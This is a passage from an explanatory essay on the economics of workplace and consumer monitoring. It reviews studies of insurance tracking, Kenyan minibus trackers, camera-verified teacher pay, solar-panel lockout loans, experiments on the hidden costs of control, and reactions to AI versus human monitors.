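| Being monitored feels like a $30 cost | $400, monitored | $520, monitored | $640, unmonitored |
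| Being monitored feels like a $93 cost | $400, monitored | $580, unmonitored | $580, unmonitored |

If monitoring bothers the middle driver as much as losing $30 would, she accepts it and pays what she paid before. She is $30 worse off than if the program had never existed, but refusing would cost her $60. If monitoring bothers her as much as losing $93 would, she refuses and pays $60 more than before. She is free to choose in both cases. Monitoring only shifts costs from one driver to another in this example, because nobody drives better. If drivers had fewer accidents, there would be savings to share.

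Jin and Vasserman estimate from drivers' choices that being monitored is, on average, as bad for a driver as losing $93, counting the hassle and effort as well as the loss of privacy. Riskier drivers dislike it more. This dislike limited how many people joined, and the unraveling didn't happen. The insurer didn't raise its prices for people who refused, mainly to satisfy state regulators. Jin and Vasserman estimate that even if the insurer had been free to choose, it would have raised premiums for those people by only 2.7 percent, because a larger increase would have sent them to other insurers. It would have done better to raise the discount for joining from 4.6 to 22.1 percent.

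Averaged over all drivers in the market, the program left drivers $11.60 a year better off and raised the insurer's profit by $7.90, while competitors lost $6.20 because the insurer won careful customers from them. Safer driving accounted for 64 percent of the net gain of $13.30. These estimates assume that competitors did not change their prices. If they had raised prices to make up for these losses, drivers who had never heard of the program would have paid for part of it.

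Refusing monitoring is probably harder now. In the three states that Jin and Vasserman used for these estimates, no other insurer offered monitoring until the second half of 2016, so a driver who disliked it could easily switch to another insurer. Consumers' Checkbook's *Should You Let Your Insurer Invade Your Privacy* reports that nine of the ten largest American insurers now have tracking programs. Some of these programs can raise a driver's rates after a bad score, and a few insurers require tracking for every customer. If careful drivers everywhere accepted monitoring, every insurer would have reason to treat refusal as a bad sign, and switching would no longer help a driver who wanted to refuse.

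The same could happen to the caterers who promised fresh fish. Once most honest caterers offer clients an AI check of their kitchen video, a caterer who refuses cameras to protect the staff's privacy will look like one who serves frozen fish.

Better AI scoring might not persuade many more drivers to volunteer for monitoring. A camera system might distinguish a driver who brakes hard to avoid a child from one who follows too closely, which the plug-in device couldn't do. But Jin and Vasserman found that the score's accuracy has little effect on how many people sign up, because most drivers aren't very worried about an unlucky score. Drivers' dislike of being monitored matters more, and a camera could increase it.

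Governments could make refusal easier by limiting what insurers may do with the data, or by banning the tracking. InsuranceNewsNet's *Researcher from University of Chicago Provides Details of New Studies and Findings* describes a 2023 law article that says California prohibits this technology and that the lives it could save far outweigh the loss of privacy. A ban protects the middle driver in the example but gives up the reduction in accidents.

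Another option is to make the insurer share its scores with competitors, so that careful drivers can take their good records elsewhere. Jin and Vasserman expect this to partly backfire, because an insurer that has to share the data gains less from collecting it. In their simulation, the insurer would offer a discount of 8.3 percent for joining instead of 22.1 percent, and monitored customers would make up 3.4 percent of the market instead of 4.4 percent. Drivers would still be slightly better off than under the prices the insurer actually charged, but worse off than if it kept the data and set its most profitable prices. The simulation covers one insurer's program and doesn't account for rivals starting their own.

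### Changes that arrive with the monitor

Comparing restaurants that installed the software at different times rules out a busy summer as the cause of higher sales, because the restaurants still waiting had the same summer, but it can't rule out other changes that came with the software. For example, Pierce and colleagues note that managers who spend less time looking for thieves can spend more time on food and service. Jin and Vasserman similarly can't tell how much of the safer driving came from the prospect of a discount and how much from knowing that the device was there.

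Researchers can narrow this down by measuring what managers do. *An Anatomy of Performance Monitoring*, a study of drive-thru restaurants, tracks how much training managers provided, and to which workers, before and after a monitoring system was installed. A trial could narrow it down further by installing the same system everywhere but sending the reports to only a random half of the managers.

If sales rose because managers had more time to improve the service, a chain that installs an AI monitor and then cuts its managers' hours to save on supervision could lose most of the gain.

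## Field trials that gave owners, schools and lenders a new way to monitor

Trucking companies and insured drivers chose whether to use a monitor, whereas in a randomized trial researchers assign monitors by chance. Economists have run only a few such trials in working businesses, and one of the most detailed followed minibuses in Nairobi.

### The minibus owner's problem

Most commuters in Nairobi travel in privately owned minibuses known as matatus. For *Monitoring in Small Firms* (2024), Kelley, Lane and Schönholzer fitted trackers to 255 of them. They randomly chose about half of the owners to see the data in a phone app, and the others had to wait six months. The drivers knew about the tracker, but the researchers didn't tell them whether the owner could see its data.

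Each owner had one minibus and hired a driver under what people in the trade call a target contract. Every morning, usually by phone, the two agree on a sum for the driver to hand over that night, typically about $30 after fuel. The driver keeps whatever he earns above the target. If he earns less, he is supposed to hand over everything. The owner pays for major repairs. Nobody signs anything and the courts are little help, so the driver's main reason to keep his word is that the owner might not hire him again tomorrow.

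The obvious alternatives to a target contract would work worse. A driver on a fixed wage could park for the afternoon and still be paid. Few drivers have enough money to pay rent on the bus in advance. If the owner and driver split the fares, the driver could gain by hiding some every day, whereas under a target contract he gains from hiding fares only when he misses the target.

An earlier version of the study, *The Impact of Monitoring Technologies on Contracts and Employee Behavior* (2019), describes three things the owner couldn't see. Drivers reached the target on only 44 percent of days, and on the other days they withheld about $7 that they owed the owner under the contract. When a day was going badly, they also had little reason to keep working, because the next few fares would go to the owner. And they took shortcuts over rough, unpaved roads to avoid traffic jams, which earned them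 extra fares but left the owner to pay for any damage to the vehicle.

The tracker showed where the bus was, how far it had gone and how long the engine had run. It couldn't count passengers, so owners still had to guess how much the driver had collected, but they could guess better. A driver who had made his usual ten trips would find it harder to claim that he had collected few fares.

### Why owners with better information asked for less

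By the end of the trial, owners who could see the data had lowered the daily payment target by about 5 percent, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Transit systems in Kenya demonstrate some potential upsides of worker monitoring technologies* (2024). The fares a driver could hide were part of what made the job worth having, so a driver who can hide less may leave unless the owner gives him something in return, such as a lower target.

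A lower target does this, and it also gives him more reason to go on working, because he starts keeping the extra fares earlier in the day.

The 2019 figures allow a rough check of this explanation. Monitored drivers hid about $1 less on days when they missed the target. If they missed it on 56 percent of days, that cost them an average of 56 cents a day. By the sixth month their target was $1.35 lower, which helped them on the other 44 percent of days and gained them an average of 59 cents a day. The two amounts almost cancel out, but the estimated fall in the target was too imprecise in that version to rule out no change.

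Repair costs fell by roughly 45 percent, and by the fourth month the owners' profits were almost 14 percent higher. Drivers worked about 10 percent longer, though 14-hour days were already common. Total fares hardly changed, so most of the extra profit came from lower repair costs.

Repair costs may have fallen partly because drivers stopped padding the bills. But large repairs also became less common, and owners pay for those directly or check them with the mechanic. The trackers also showed that monitored drivers stayed about 400 meters closer to their licensed routes.

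Owners achieved this while dismissing very few drivers. Kelley and colleagues counted 17 dismissals in the whole study, too few to show whether monitoring made dismissal more likely. Owners with the data seem to have reprimanded their drivers somewhat more often in the first four months, and less often by the sixth. This fits the deterrence condition, in which a rarely imposed penalty can work as long as the driver expects the owner to notice a breach.

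### Who gained from the trackers

Monitored drivers earned about as much as the others but worked longer, according to the UC Santa Cruz version of the paper. (The 2019 version reports that their hourly pay did not change.) A third version, *Monitoring in Target Contracts* (2021), estimates what the arrangement was worth to each side, after allowing for the effort and risk of the work. Before monitoring, the job was worth $442 more to the driver than his next-best option. Monitoring reduced that surplus by $31 and raised the owner's by $41. By this estimate, three-quarters of the owner's gain came from the driver's surplus, and the other $10 was new value.

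The direction of this result is more believable than the amounts. The underlying model predicts that monitoring raises profit by $1.18 a day, but the measured increase was $3.62. The model also assumes that people value a dollar 100 days from now at only 37 cents, so it gives little weight to gains years away.

The drivers seem to have been happy with the trackers. UC Santa Cruz reports that 98 percent preferred driving with the device, mainly because it improved their relationship with the owner. Drivers who took good care of the bus had struggled to convince suspicious owners that they did, and the tracker gave them a record. In a game the researchers ran with real money, owners who had seen the data also entrusted about 30 percent more to their drivers. Still, some drivers may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear, and many didn't answer one of the follow-up surveys.

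At the end of the study, the average owner was willing to pay about $45 for the system, although the device had cost the researchers $125 and they calculated that it would pay for itself in under three months. Owners may have been short of cash or doubted that the savings would last. In either case, small businesses may not buy a monitor until its price is far below its apparent benefits.

Unlike American trucking companies, the matatu owners didn't change who owned the vehicles. Kelley and colleagues suggest this is because few drivers could afford a minibus. The drivers had also never owned their minibuses, so there were no owner-operators to replace. Owners with the data were about 13 percentage points more likely to add another vehicle, but Kelley and colleagues call the evidence for growth only suggestive.

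### Owners ignored the danger to passengers

Matatus make up 11 percent of Kenya's registered vehicles but account for about 70 percent of passenger casualties. The app therefore had a separate safety page, with an alert for every instance of speeding, sharp braking, sharp turning or sudden acceleration. It also gave the driver a daily thumbs up or thumbs down. Kelley and colleagues found no significant change in any of these behaviors.

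Drivers in the trial cut down on driving that damaged the bus. UC Santa Cruz names public safety as the most obvious benefit, but this confuses damage to the bus with danger to people. Speeding through a crowd can kill someone without damaging the bus, and a detour over potholes may do no more than break a shock absorber.

Suppose a driver races another minibus to a stop and collects $2 in extra fares. On average, the race costs the owner $1 in fines and repairs, and costs passengers and pedestrians $10 in injuries. The owner and the driver together are $1 better off, so the owner has little reason to forbid racing, even if a tracker shows every race.

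The researchers then offered some drivers $6 at the start of the day and took some of it back for each safety violation. Speeding and sharp braking fell, but sharp turning and sudden acceleration didn't. When the payments stopped after a month, speeding returned almost to its old level. The trackers had recorded speeding all along, so it was the payments that had reduced it.

*Safer Driving for a Price* (Schönholzer, Lane and Kelley, 2026) reports similar results for a payment scheme on 203 Kenyan minibuses. Speeding fell by 29 percent and harsh braking by 13 percent. The researchers found little sign that drivers shifted their reckless driving to times and places the scheme didn't cover. The improvement faded quickly, and they conclude that lasting change would take sustained enforcement or stronger incentives.

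In a small trial in Addis Ababa, Adego, Demeke and colleagues (2026) compared payments with publicity. *The Effect of Incentive Structures on Driver Behavior and Urban Road Safety*, their report for the International Growth Centre, covers 50 minibus drivers who also worked under target contracts. Over six weeks, some drivers had their safety scores posted weekly in a Telegram group of fellow drivers. Others started each week with a bonus of 1,000 birr and lost 100 birr each time they sped or braked suddenly.

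Publicity seemed to reduce alerts by one or two a week, while the payments had no clear effect. These results don't show that shame works better than money. The researchers let some drivers choose their group, which left fewer than 30 randomly assigned drivers. Many drivers refused to take part because they didn't want to be tracked, and those who agreed seem to have been unusually careful. Before the scheme began, the median driver set off only one alert a week. He would have collected 900 birr without changing anything, so he could earn only 100 birr more by driving better.

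In both trials, an outsider had to supply the reward for safety. If a city wants monitoring to protect pedestrians, it probably has to base its own fines or payments on the data, or make owners pay for more of the harm their buses cause. Simply requiring trackers would help owners reduce their repair bills.

### Photographs and pay in Indian schools

Seva Mandir, a charity in the Indian state of Rajasthan, runs village schools with one teacher each, so a school closes when its teacher stays home. In 2003, teachers were absent 44 percent of the time, even though the charity scolded them and threatened to dismiss those who were often away.

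Duflo, Hanna and Ryan (2012), in *Incentives Work*, tested paying teachers according to photographic records of their attendance. In 57 randomly chosen schools, a student photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day, using a camera with a tamper-proof clock. A day counted only if the two pictures were at least five hours apart and each showed at least eight children. Teachers in these schools received 500 rupees a month for up to ten days of work, plus 50 rupees for each further day. A teacher who worked 20 days earned 1,000 rupees, or about $23 at the time. Teachers in 56 comparison schools earned 1,000 rupees a month whether they came or not.

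The researchers measured attendance in both groups with unannounced visits. Over 30 months, teachers were absent 21 percent of the time in the schools with cameras and 42 percent in the others. The threat of dismissal evidently did little to deter absence in the comparison schools, and Seva Mandir fired no teachers during the trial.

The trial introduced the cameras and the new pay together, so a simple comparison can't show which of them mattered. But Duflo and colleagues could use the pay rule to separate the two effects. A teacher who has worked only four days, with five left in the month, can't get past ten days, so coming in tomorrow earns her nothing extra. From the first of the next month, each day she works again brings her closer to the bonus. The camera is there in both months, so if she comes in more often after the month changes, the pay is the likely reason.

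Duflo and colleagues used patterns like this to build a model of when teachers come to work. With the bonus set to zero, the model closely predicted attendance in the comparison schools, which had no cameras. By this estimate, pay accounts for the difference in attendance, and being watched added little. Seva Mandir still needed the cameras to know whom to pay.

Paying for attendance didn't lead teachers to turn up and do nothing, although a bonus for cleaning could lead a carer to neglect keeping a client company. When schools were open on the unannounced visits, teachers in both groups were equally likely to be teaching. After a year, test scores were 0.17 standard deviations higher in the schools with cameras. After two and a half years, pupils at those schools were 10 percentage points more likely to have moved on to a regular primary school, which required passing a test. The hard part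 for these teachers was probably getting to school, and once there, they had little to gain by not teaching.

The pay formula also mattered. Duflo and colleagues calculate that Seva Mandir could have got the same attendance for 22 percent less by paying 75 rupees for each day after the twenty-first instead of 50 rupees for each day after the tenth. Reliable attendance records make many pay formulas possible, and an employer may not find the best one at first.

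### Which workers cheat when checks become rarer

Monitoring can also be tested by reducing it. In *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002) studied telephone call centers where the employer varied how closely it monitored its staff. The 768 workers phoned people to ask for donations to a nonprofit, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators*.

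A significant share of the workers cheated more when the employer checked less, as economic models assume, but many others did not. Those who did tended to see the employer as unfair or uncaring, according to a summary by the Innovation Growth Lab. The summary reports a 78 percent difference between the two groups' responses, measured by the ratio of bad calls to good ones.

As with the caterers, whether a cheap monitor is worth its false alarms depends on how many people would cheat if no one checked. The call center results suggest that this number depends partly on how an employer treats its employees, so the same monitor could be worth buying at one company but not at another.

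But the researchers couldn't assign workers' opinions at random. Someone who already cheats may call the employer unfair to justify it, and in that case treating people better might not reduce cheating. If the opinion comes first, an employer who monitors in a way that seems unfair may cause some of the cheating it then detects. Experiments on motivation test this more directly.

### Switching off the solar panel

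Fenix International, the largest supplier of home solar systems in Uganda, already knew which customers had missed a payment, but it had trouble acting on this because sending someone to a remote village to repossess a solar panel can cost more than the panel is worth. Fenix could, however, switch the system off remotely and switch it on again when the customer paid. In *Digital Collateral*, Gertler, Green and Wolfram (2021) tested what this power was worth when Fenix offered its customers cash loans for school fees.

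Fenix offered some customers a loan secured by their solar system, which it would switch off if they fell behind. It offered others the same loan without that threat. It offered a third group the secured loan, but those who accepted then learned that Fenix wouldn't switch off their system after all.

The surprise shows why secured loans do better. People in the third group had agreed to the same terms as those with secured loans, so if they repaid less than that group, it must be because they no longer faced the threat. That difference measures moral hazard. Since they now faced the same consequences as people with unsecured loans, any higher repayment than in that group must be because the threat had put off some bad risks at the start. This second difference measures adverse selection, the problem of bad risks taking out loans.

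The threat put some people off. Of those offered a secured loan, 44 percent took it, compared with 51 percent of those offered an unsecured one. Borrowers with secured loans repaid an average of 73 percent of what they owed, compared with 62 percent for those with unsecured loans, and the share who repaid in full was 19 percentage points higher. Roughly two-thirds of the improvement came from less moral hazard and one-third from less adverse selection.

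A lender can also screen borrowers without being able to switch anything off. In *Screening with Cash Deposits in Digital Credit Markets*, Gertler, Green and Wolfram tested a loan that required a temporary cash deposit, which the lender returned in full. The deposit gave borrowers no extra reason to repay. But riskier applicants were less likely to take the loan, and repayment improved substantially.

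The published version of *Digital Collateral* reports that the solar lockout raised the lender's annual rate of return by 49 percentage points, compared with 38 points in the 2023 revision of the working paper. Fenix, the lender, still lost money on secured loans to the riskiest third of borrowers. But it had relaxed its usual requirements and offered larger loans for the trial, and secured loans under its normal rules were profitable in every risk group.

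Unsecured loans lost too much money for a commercial lender to offer them, so the lockout made possible a loan that otherwise wouldn't exist. Among families offered either kind of loan, the share of children enrolled in school rose from 88 to 91 percent, and spending on each child's schooling rose by 26 percent. The researchers found no significant harm to the families' finances.

The median household with a secured loan had its solar system switched off, and so went without its electricity, for 50 of the first 200 days. Some families may have chosen not to pay when they didn't need the electricity, and they could get the system back, unlike after an ordinary repossession. But a lender can sell a repossessed car, whereas a solar panel that is switched off benefits no one. Gertler and colleagues show that a harsher lockout could leave people worse off overall even if it improved repayment,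 and that a moderate one may be best.

A lender also can't tell from a payment record whether a family has lost its income or would rather spend the money on something else. If an AI system could tell the two apart, the lender could leave the lights on for the family that lost its income. But as in Crémer's example of the late deliveries, borrowers who expect to be forgiven may take less care to avoid trouble.

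Lenders already use the method for more than solar panels. Gertler and colleagues describe loans secured by smartphones in Mexico and India, and report that lenders have put starter interrupts in more than two million American cars. Ford has filed for a patent on technology to turn off a car's air conditioning or stereo when the buyer falls behind on payments. As more products connect to the internet, more people will own something that a lender can disable. A family with no savings could then offer such a product as collateral, but the family would also depend on the lender to keep accurate records.

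### Did the contract change, or only the behavior?

| Trial | What happened to the contract | What happened to behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Nairobi minibus owners | Same kind of contract, with a target about 5 percent lower | Longer hours and less damage, but no safer driving |
| Addis Ababa drivers | Owners' contracts stayed the same, and researchers added scores or bonuses | Perhaps slightly safer driving with public scores |
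| Indian teachers | Pay now depended on attendance | Half as much absence |
| Call-center workers | No change, only fewer checks | More cheating by some workers |
| Ugandan borrowers | The solar system became collateral | More loans repaid in full |

The contract changed most in India and Uganda, where a single organization wrote the terms and could rewrite them for everyone at once. The Nairobi owners were also free to offer something new, such as a wage, but all of them kept the target contract. Kelley and colleagues think more would have changed if the trial had lasted another year and covered more of the buses on each route.

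A simpler explanation may be that owners use target contracts mostly because they can't see the fares, and the tracker didn't show them the fares. A camera with software that counts passengers could. An owner who knew how much the driver had collected could pay a basic wage plus a share of the fares, so a bad day wouldn't leave the driver with almost nothing. The choice of what to measure may therefore affect contracts more than the accuracy of the measurement.

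The trials leave large gaps in the evidence. The Nairobi owners each had one minibus, and only about a quarter of matatu owners met the study's conditions. Managers at a company with 500 buses might use the data differently. Owners saw the data for only six months before the comparison ended, and the pilot in Addis Ababa lasted six weeks. The Indian trial was much longer, but it covered only one charity's schools.

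The most important gap in the evidence is how widespread monitoring would affect drivers' wages. Fewer than 1 percent of Nairobi's minibuses had an owner who could see the data, so a driver who disliked the new arrangement could look for work with an owner who couldn't. That may be why owners had to lower the target. If every owner had a tracker, drivers would have no unmonitored job to move to, and owners might not have to lower it.

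Owners could also gain less from longer hours if every driver worked them. One driver can win passengers from other minibuses by making an extra trip, but if every driver makes one, they mostly compete for the same passengers. But if monitoring led many owners to buy a second minibus, they would need more drivers, which would raise drivers' pay. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would have to give the trackers to every owner in some cities and none in others.

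## Experiments on how people respond to being watched

Many psychologists and some economists argue that people often do more than they have to, because they enjoy the work or want to repay someone's trust, and that monitoring them can destroy this motivation. Economists call this crowding out. Agency models exclude it by assuming that monitoring doesn't change how willing people are to work. If crowding out is strong enough, an employer who monitors could get less effort than one who doesn't, even if the monitoring is free.

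### The hidden costs of control

The best-known test is a game in Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld's 2006 paper *The Hidden Costs of Control*. Two strangers, an agent and a principal, play it once. The agent starts with 120 points and the principal with none. The agent can give away any number of points, and the principal receives two for each one. Before the agent decides, the principal can either require a minimum gift or leave the choice free. Agents state in advance what they would give in each case, so the researchers can see how the same person responds to control and to trust.

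A selfish agent gives nothing when free and exactly the minimum when controlled. A principal who expects selfishness should therefore always set the minimum.

| Minimum the principal could require | Average gift without the requirement | Average gift with it | Share of principals who required it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 | 26% |
| 10 | 23.0 | 17.5 | 29% |
| 20 | 17.4 | 25.4 | 48% |

When the minimum they could impose was 10, principals could expect 46 points if they left the agent free and 35 if they imposed it. Imposing a minimum earned them more only when it was 20, high enough to make up for the lost goodwill.

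Whether control raises the average gift also depends on the share of agents who are selfish. Suppose selfish agents give nothing when free and 10 when forced to, while generous agents give 40 when free and 20 when they feel distrusted. If half of the agents are selfish, control lowers the average gift from 20 to 15. If 80 percent are selfish, control raises it from 8 to 12. If two-thirds are selfish, the average is the same with or without control.

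Agents gave more when the experimenters imposed the minimum of 10 than when the principal chose to impose it. They apparently objected to the principal's distrust more than to the limit itself. If so, people may resent monitoring less when a law or an industry-wide rule requires it than when their boss chooses it.

Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011), in *Hidden costs of control*, repeated the game four times with 476 students, using the two lower minimums. Many agents again gave less when controlled, but the loss was usually smaller than what the principal gained from forcing selfish agents to give something. FORRT's *The Hidden Costs of Control*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the outcome as mixed.

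Ziegelmeyer and colleagues also asked their subjects how motivated they would feel in imaginary jobs with and without controls. The answers were much like those in the original study, even though behavior in the game was not. To investigate this difference, the researchers ran the game with another 228 people, who received a flat fee whatever they chose. In this version, the hidden costs of control clearly outweighed its benefits.

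People therefore seem to object to control more strongly when acting on the objection has no financial consequences, which is a reason to discount studies that ask people to imagine being monitored. The game is also only indirect evidence about monitoring, because the principal limits what the agent can do but doesn't check anything.

### When audits raise effort and when they stop helping

*Does Monitoring Decrease Work Effort?* (Dickinson and Villeval, 2004) tested monitoring more directly, with 182 students in Lyon. The agent had one minute to climb a hidden curve on a computer screen by clicking, and the height reached was the output. The principal wanted a height of 75. Agents could reach 40 without spending any points, but to reach 75 they had to spend an average of 20 points on faster moves.

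The principal chose the chance of an audit, from 0 to 100 percent, and told the agent. Agents earned 100 points unless an audit caught them below the target, in which case they earned 60 points for a height of at least 40 and 20 points for anything less. A selfish agent who stopped at 40 would save 20 points but risk losing 40, so an audit chance of 50 percent should have been just enough to make the agent meet the target.

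In half of the rounds, the players were anonymous and changed partners every round. In the other half, they kept the same partner, after spending five minutes face to face asking about each other's siblings, hobbies and favorite music. Some principals earned 2.5 points for each unit of output, and others received a fixed sum.

Among strangers, raising the chance of an audit by ten percentage points raised output by about 1.1 units, as agency theory predicts. More auditing also raised output among partners who had met when the principal had a fixed income. But when the principal profited from the work, the estimated effect among these partners was almost exactly zero.

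Dickinson and Villeval describe this last result as crowding out. With no auditing, these agents' estimated output was 4.3 units higher than that of strangers, and this advantage disappeared at an audit chance of about 40 percent. Acquaintance and auditing seem to have been substitutes. The raw averages suggest that frequent audits may even have lowered output among partners who had met, but the difference from strangers was too small to be statistically convincing. The published version, *Does monitoring decrease work effort?* (2008), also finds crowding out only above a certain level of monitoring.

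Principals chose to rely on trust, with no chance of an audit, in only 53 of 1,820 rounds, though an audit chance of up to 20 percent cost them nothing. About a quarter of the agents who knew there would be no audit still reached the target.

Principals who had met their partner earned an average of 93 points when they didn't audit and 68 when they audited more than half of the time. A 60 percent chance of an audit cost the principal 24 points, which is nearly the whole difference, so the gap is not a strong argument for trust. If an AI could do the audits for almost nothing, most of that loss would disappear. The agents' resentment would remain, and in this experiment it was enough to make auditing useless, though not clearly harmful, between people who had met.

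### Workers who hid their best methods

Monitoring can also reduce output without reducing workers' motivation. *The Transparency Paradox* (Bernstein, 2012) studied a Chinese factory that could make two million mobile devices a week. Managers could see across the whole floor, and the color of each person's hat showed their job. Three students who had grown up in China took jobs on the assembly lines without telling their coworkers they were doing research.

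The coworkers soon taught them the official procedure, for use when a manager was near, and a faster one for when nobody was watching. For example, workers were supposed to put bar-code stickers on protective covers one at a time, fit each cover to a circuit board, and later take every board out of its rack to scan it. When nobody was watching, they scanned the stickers while they were still on the roll and stuck them onto a whole tray of covers. One student estimated that this made applying the stickers at least four times faster. When lookouts warned the line that a manager was coming, everyone returned to the official procedure.

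The workers had several reasons to hide these improvements and leave the suggestion boxes empty. Managers wanted data showing that a new method was better, which workers had no way to collect. If something went wrong, managers would blame whoever had not followed the posted instructions. It could also seem rude to improve on a procedure in front of the person who had designed it.

Bernstein went back with two more students, planning to test an increase in visibility. When engineers put up a curtain to separate two lines, a worker remarked that they could be much more productive if it went all the way around. Bernstein tested that idea instead. Two of the factory's 16 similar lines, chosen at random, worked behind curtains for five months. Each line had a day crew and a night crew, so four crews had curtains and 28 did not.

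Output on the curtained lines rose from 216 to 240 defect-free devices an hour, while output on the others fell from 219 to 218. The relative gain was about 11 percent, or nearer 7 percent in estimates that allow for lasting differences between lines. The workers were paid a flat rate per shift, and a simple agency model would predict that they would do less once managers couldn't see them.

According to the workers, about a third of the gain came from fixing small problems on the spot, such as moving people to wherever work was piling up. Another third came from trying new ideas. On one line, a supervisor had workers copy down the English error messages they couldn't read, found an engineer to translate them, and posted the translations beside the computer. The rest came from fewer interruptions and no longer needing to put on a show for visitors.

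Only two lines had curtains, so an unusual crew could have affected the result a good deal. The output figures are also per line, not per worker. Before the experiment, lines sometimes used more people than the rules allowed and sent the extras away when a manager came. If the curtains made this easier, some of the gain could have come from extra workers.

The curtains hid how the workers did the job, but managers could still see how much they produced. Computers counted every finished device, and analysts noticed the improvement after about a month. Workers even asked for a large screen inside the curtain to show their progress towards the target.

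An AI model that compared factory video with the posted instructions would correctly report the sticker shortcut as a breach. Even a monitor with no false alarms would lower output by enforcing a bad procedure. Lookouts wouldn't help against a camera that is always on, so the workers would have to use the slow method all day.

A company could instead use AI to find the faster methods and teach them to everyone. But workers would have reason to keep hiding their methods if they expected management to raise the targets. Giving workers privacy is also riskier when a hidden shortcut can hurt someone. In an aircraft factory, for example, a faster but unsafe way to tighten bolts might not affect any output figure until a part failed.

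### Hundreds of results, and an average effect near zero

The meta-analysis *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) pooled 233 results from studies of 70 groups of people. The table gives the average correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

| Outcome | Correlation with monitoring |
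|---|---|
| Performance | −0.01 |
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 |
| Stress | 0.11 |
| Counterproductive behavior, such as loafing or wasting resources | 0.09 |

These effects are small. If an employer monitored half of its workers, a correlation of 0.11 would mean that about 54 percent of the monitored workers had above-average stress, compared with 46 percent of the unmonitored workers. Before starting, Siegel and colleagues registered a prediction that monitoring would improve performance.

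The figure for counterproductive behavior is hard to interpret because workers may retaliate against monitoring, but employers may also monitor more closely where people already misbehave.

A 2023 meta-analysis by Ravid, White and colleagues, covering 94 samples and 23,461 people, found no evidence that monitoring improves performance. Monitored workers were more stressed, whatever form the monitoring took. An earlier version, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (2020), found that workers had better attitudes when employers were open about the monitoring and made it less invasive. It also found no gain in performance from monitoring without an explicit purpose.

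Other reviews have been more favorable to monitoring. Carroll (2006) pooled studies in which employers used electronic monitoring to give workers feedback, and found that more monitoring was associated with better performance. *The Invisible Eye?*, a field study of call-center work, found that employees who were assessed more often handled calls better.

An average near zero can combine gains in some places with losses in others, and the field trials suggest what separates them. In India, the cameras recorded whether a teacher had come to school, which was plainly part of the job. The Chinese managers were watching for compliance with a procedure that got in the way of the job. A meta-analysis that codes both as monitoring can't distinguish them.

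The studies also differed in whether pay depended on monitoring. Pay seems to explain nearly all of the Indian teachers' improvement, and in Nairobi speeding fell only when payments depended on the tracker data. Participants in many laboratory studies have little at stake. In one that Siegel and colleagues cite, students put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes. Monitoring that has no consequences probably doesn't have the same effect as monitoring that determines someone's wages.

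The purpose of the monitoring was also clear in both trials. A teacher could see why a school wanted proof of attendance, and a careful Nairobi driver could use the tracker to answer an owner's suspicions. Dickinson and Villeval's results also suggest that purpose matters. Agents responded well to audits when the principal's income was fixed, perhaps because they saw the audits as a way to enforce a fair rule rather than to get more out of them.

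However, employers may not be able to get the benefits of monitoring without the stress. Siegel and colleagues found signs that monitoring is worse for workers' well-being when it is combined with performance targets and feedback, which are two of the main ways to use monitoring records to improve work. They also think that laboratory studies probably understate the effects on satisfaction, stress and performance at real workplaces, where people may be measured constantly for a year rather than during a five-minute task.

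None of this evidence cleanly separates the three explanations. Researchers could do so by installing the same monitoring system in many workplaces and randomly varying whether pay depends on the data and whether managers explain what the monitoring is for.

### Does it matter if the watcher is an AI?

Rachel Schlund and Emily Zitek found that people mind an AI monitor more than a human one, even though software doesn't gossip or think badly of them. Their 2024 paper, *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy and increased resistance*, reports four experiments.

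In two of the experiments, participants thought up ideas for a theme park while either a research assistant or a supposed AI monitored them over a video call. Partway through, the monitor told them that they weren't producing enough ideas and should try harder. The words were the same in both cases, but participants who thought they came from an AI then produced fewer ideas. In one of these two experiments, more than 30 percent of participants with the supposed AI monitor criticized the surveillance, compared with about 7 percent of those with a human monitor.

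In the other two experiments, 107 people recalled times when someone or something had monitored them, and 814 imagined working in a call center. Both groups reported less autonomy under algorithmic monitoring and more intention to resist it, for instance by quitting. The effect was weaker when the researchers described the call center's algorithm as a way to help employees improve rather than to evaluate them.

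The theme-park experiments are the stronger evidence because they measured what people did. But they were small, with 157 and 117 participants, and lasted only minutes. The "AI" was also only a label on a few scripted messages. People might react differently to a model that had followed the whole discussion and gave useful advice, or even more negatively if it seemed to miss nothing. The call-center result depends on what participants imagined, and Ziegelmeyer and colleagues' flat-fee experiment shows how much people can overstate their resistance when resisting doesn't lower their pay.

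*Humans judge, algorithms nudge* (Roshni Raveendhran and Nathanael Fast, 2021) reports an apparently contradictory result from experiments in which people were more willing to accept behavior tracking when only technology was involved than when a person did the tracking. Participants expected less negative judgment from software, which made them feel more autonomous.

The two findings may be compatible. People seem comfortable with software that collects information about them unless it also criticizes their work. If that is right, an AI that privately reminds a salesperson to explain the cancellation fee should provoke less resistance than one that scores every call for the boss. But an employer who needs proof of a breach can't keep the record private, so the more acceptable design does less to make an agreement enforceable.

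### Feeling free and having a right to be left alone

These experiments measure autonomy as a feeling. Participants rate how free they felt to decide for themselves how to act or do the task, and the researchers compare the average ratings of people with different monitors. The ratings are useful for predicting who will resist, quit or work less.

Experiments on how people respond to being watched can't settle whether people are entitled to some unobserved time. Someone who doesn't know about a hidden camera in the break room will report no loss of autonomy, but most people would say the employer has wronged them. A cashier who steals may feel much less free once there is a camera above the till, but few would say the cashier has a right to have it removed. Workers can also get used to being watched, which would raise their autonomy ratings without changing what the employer sees.

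The same applies to arguments from productivity. Bernstein's curtains made privacy profitable, so a company could adopt them for profit alone. If a later experiment found that an AI camera raised output by 20 percent and that workers barely noticed it, the company would no longer have a business reason to keep the curtains, but anyone who thinks workers have a right to privacy would still object to the camera.

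## Surveys and records of AI monitoring at work, and the laws that now limit it

Surveys show that monitoring at work is common, but they are much less clear about how much of it involves AI. In 2024 the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, asked more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries whether their companies provided any of 15 kinds of software for instructing, monitoring or evaluating workers. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* summarizes their answers.

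| Share of companies with software to | United States | France, Germany, Italy and Spain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct workers | About 90% | 69% | 25% |
| Monitor workers | About 90% | 67% | 32% |
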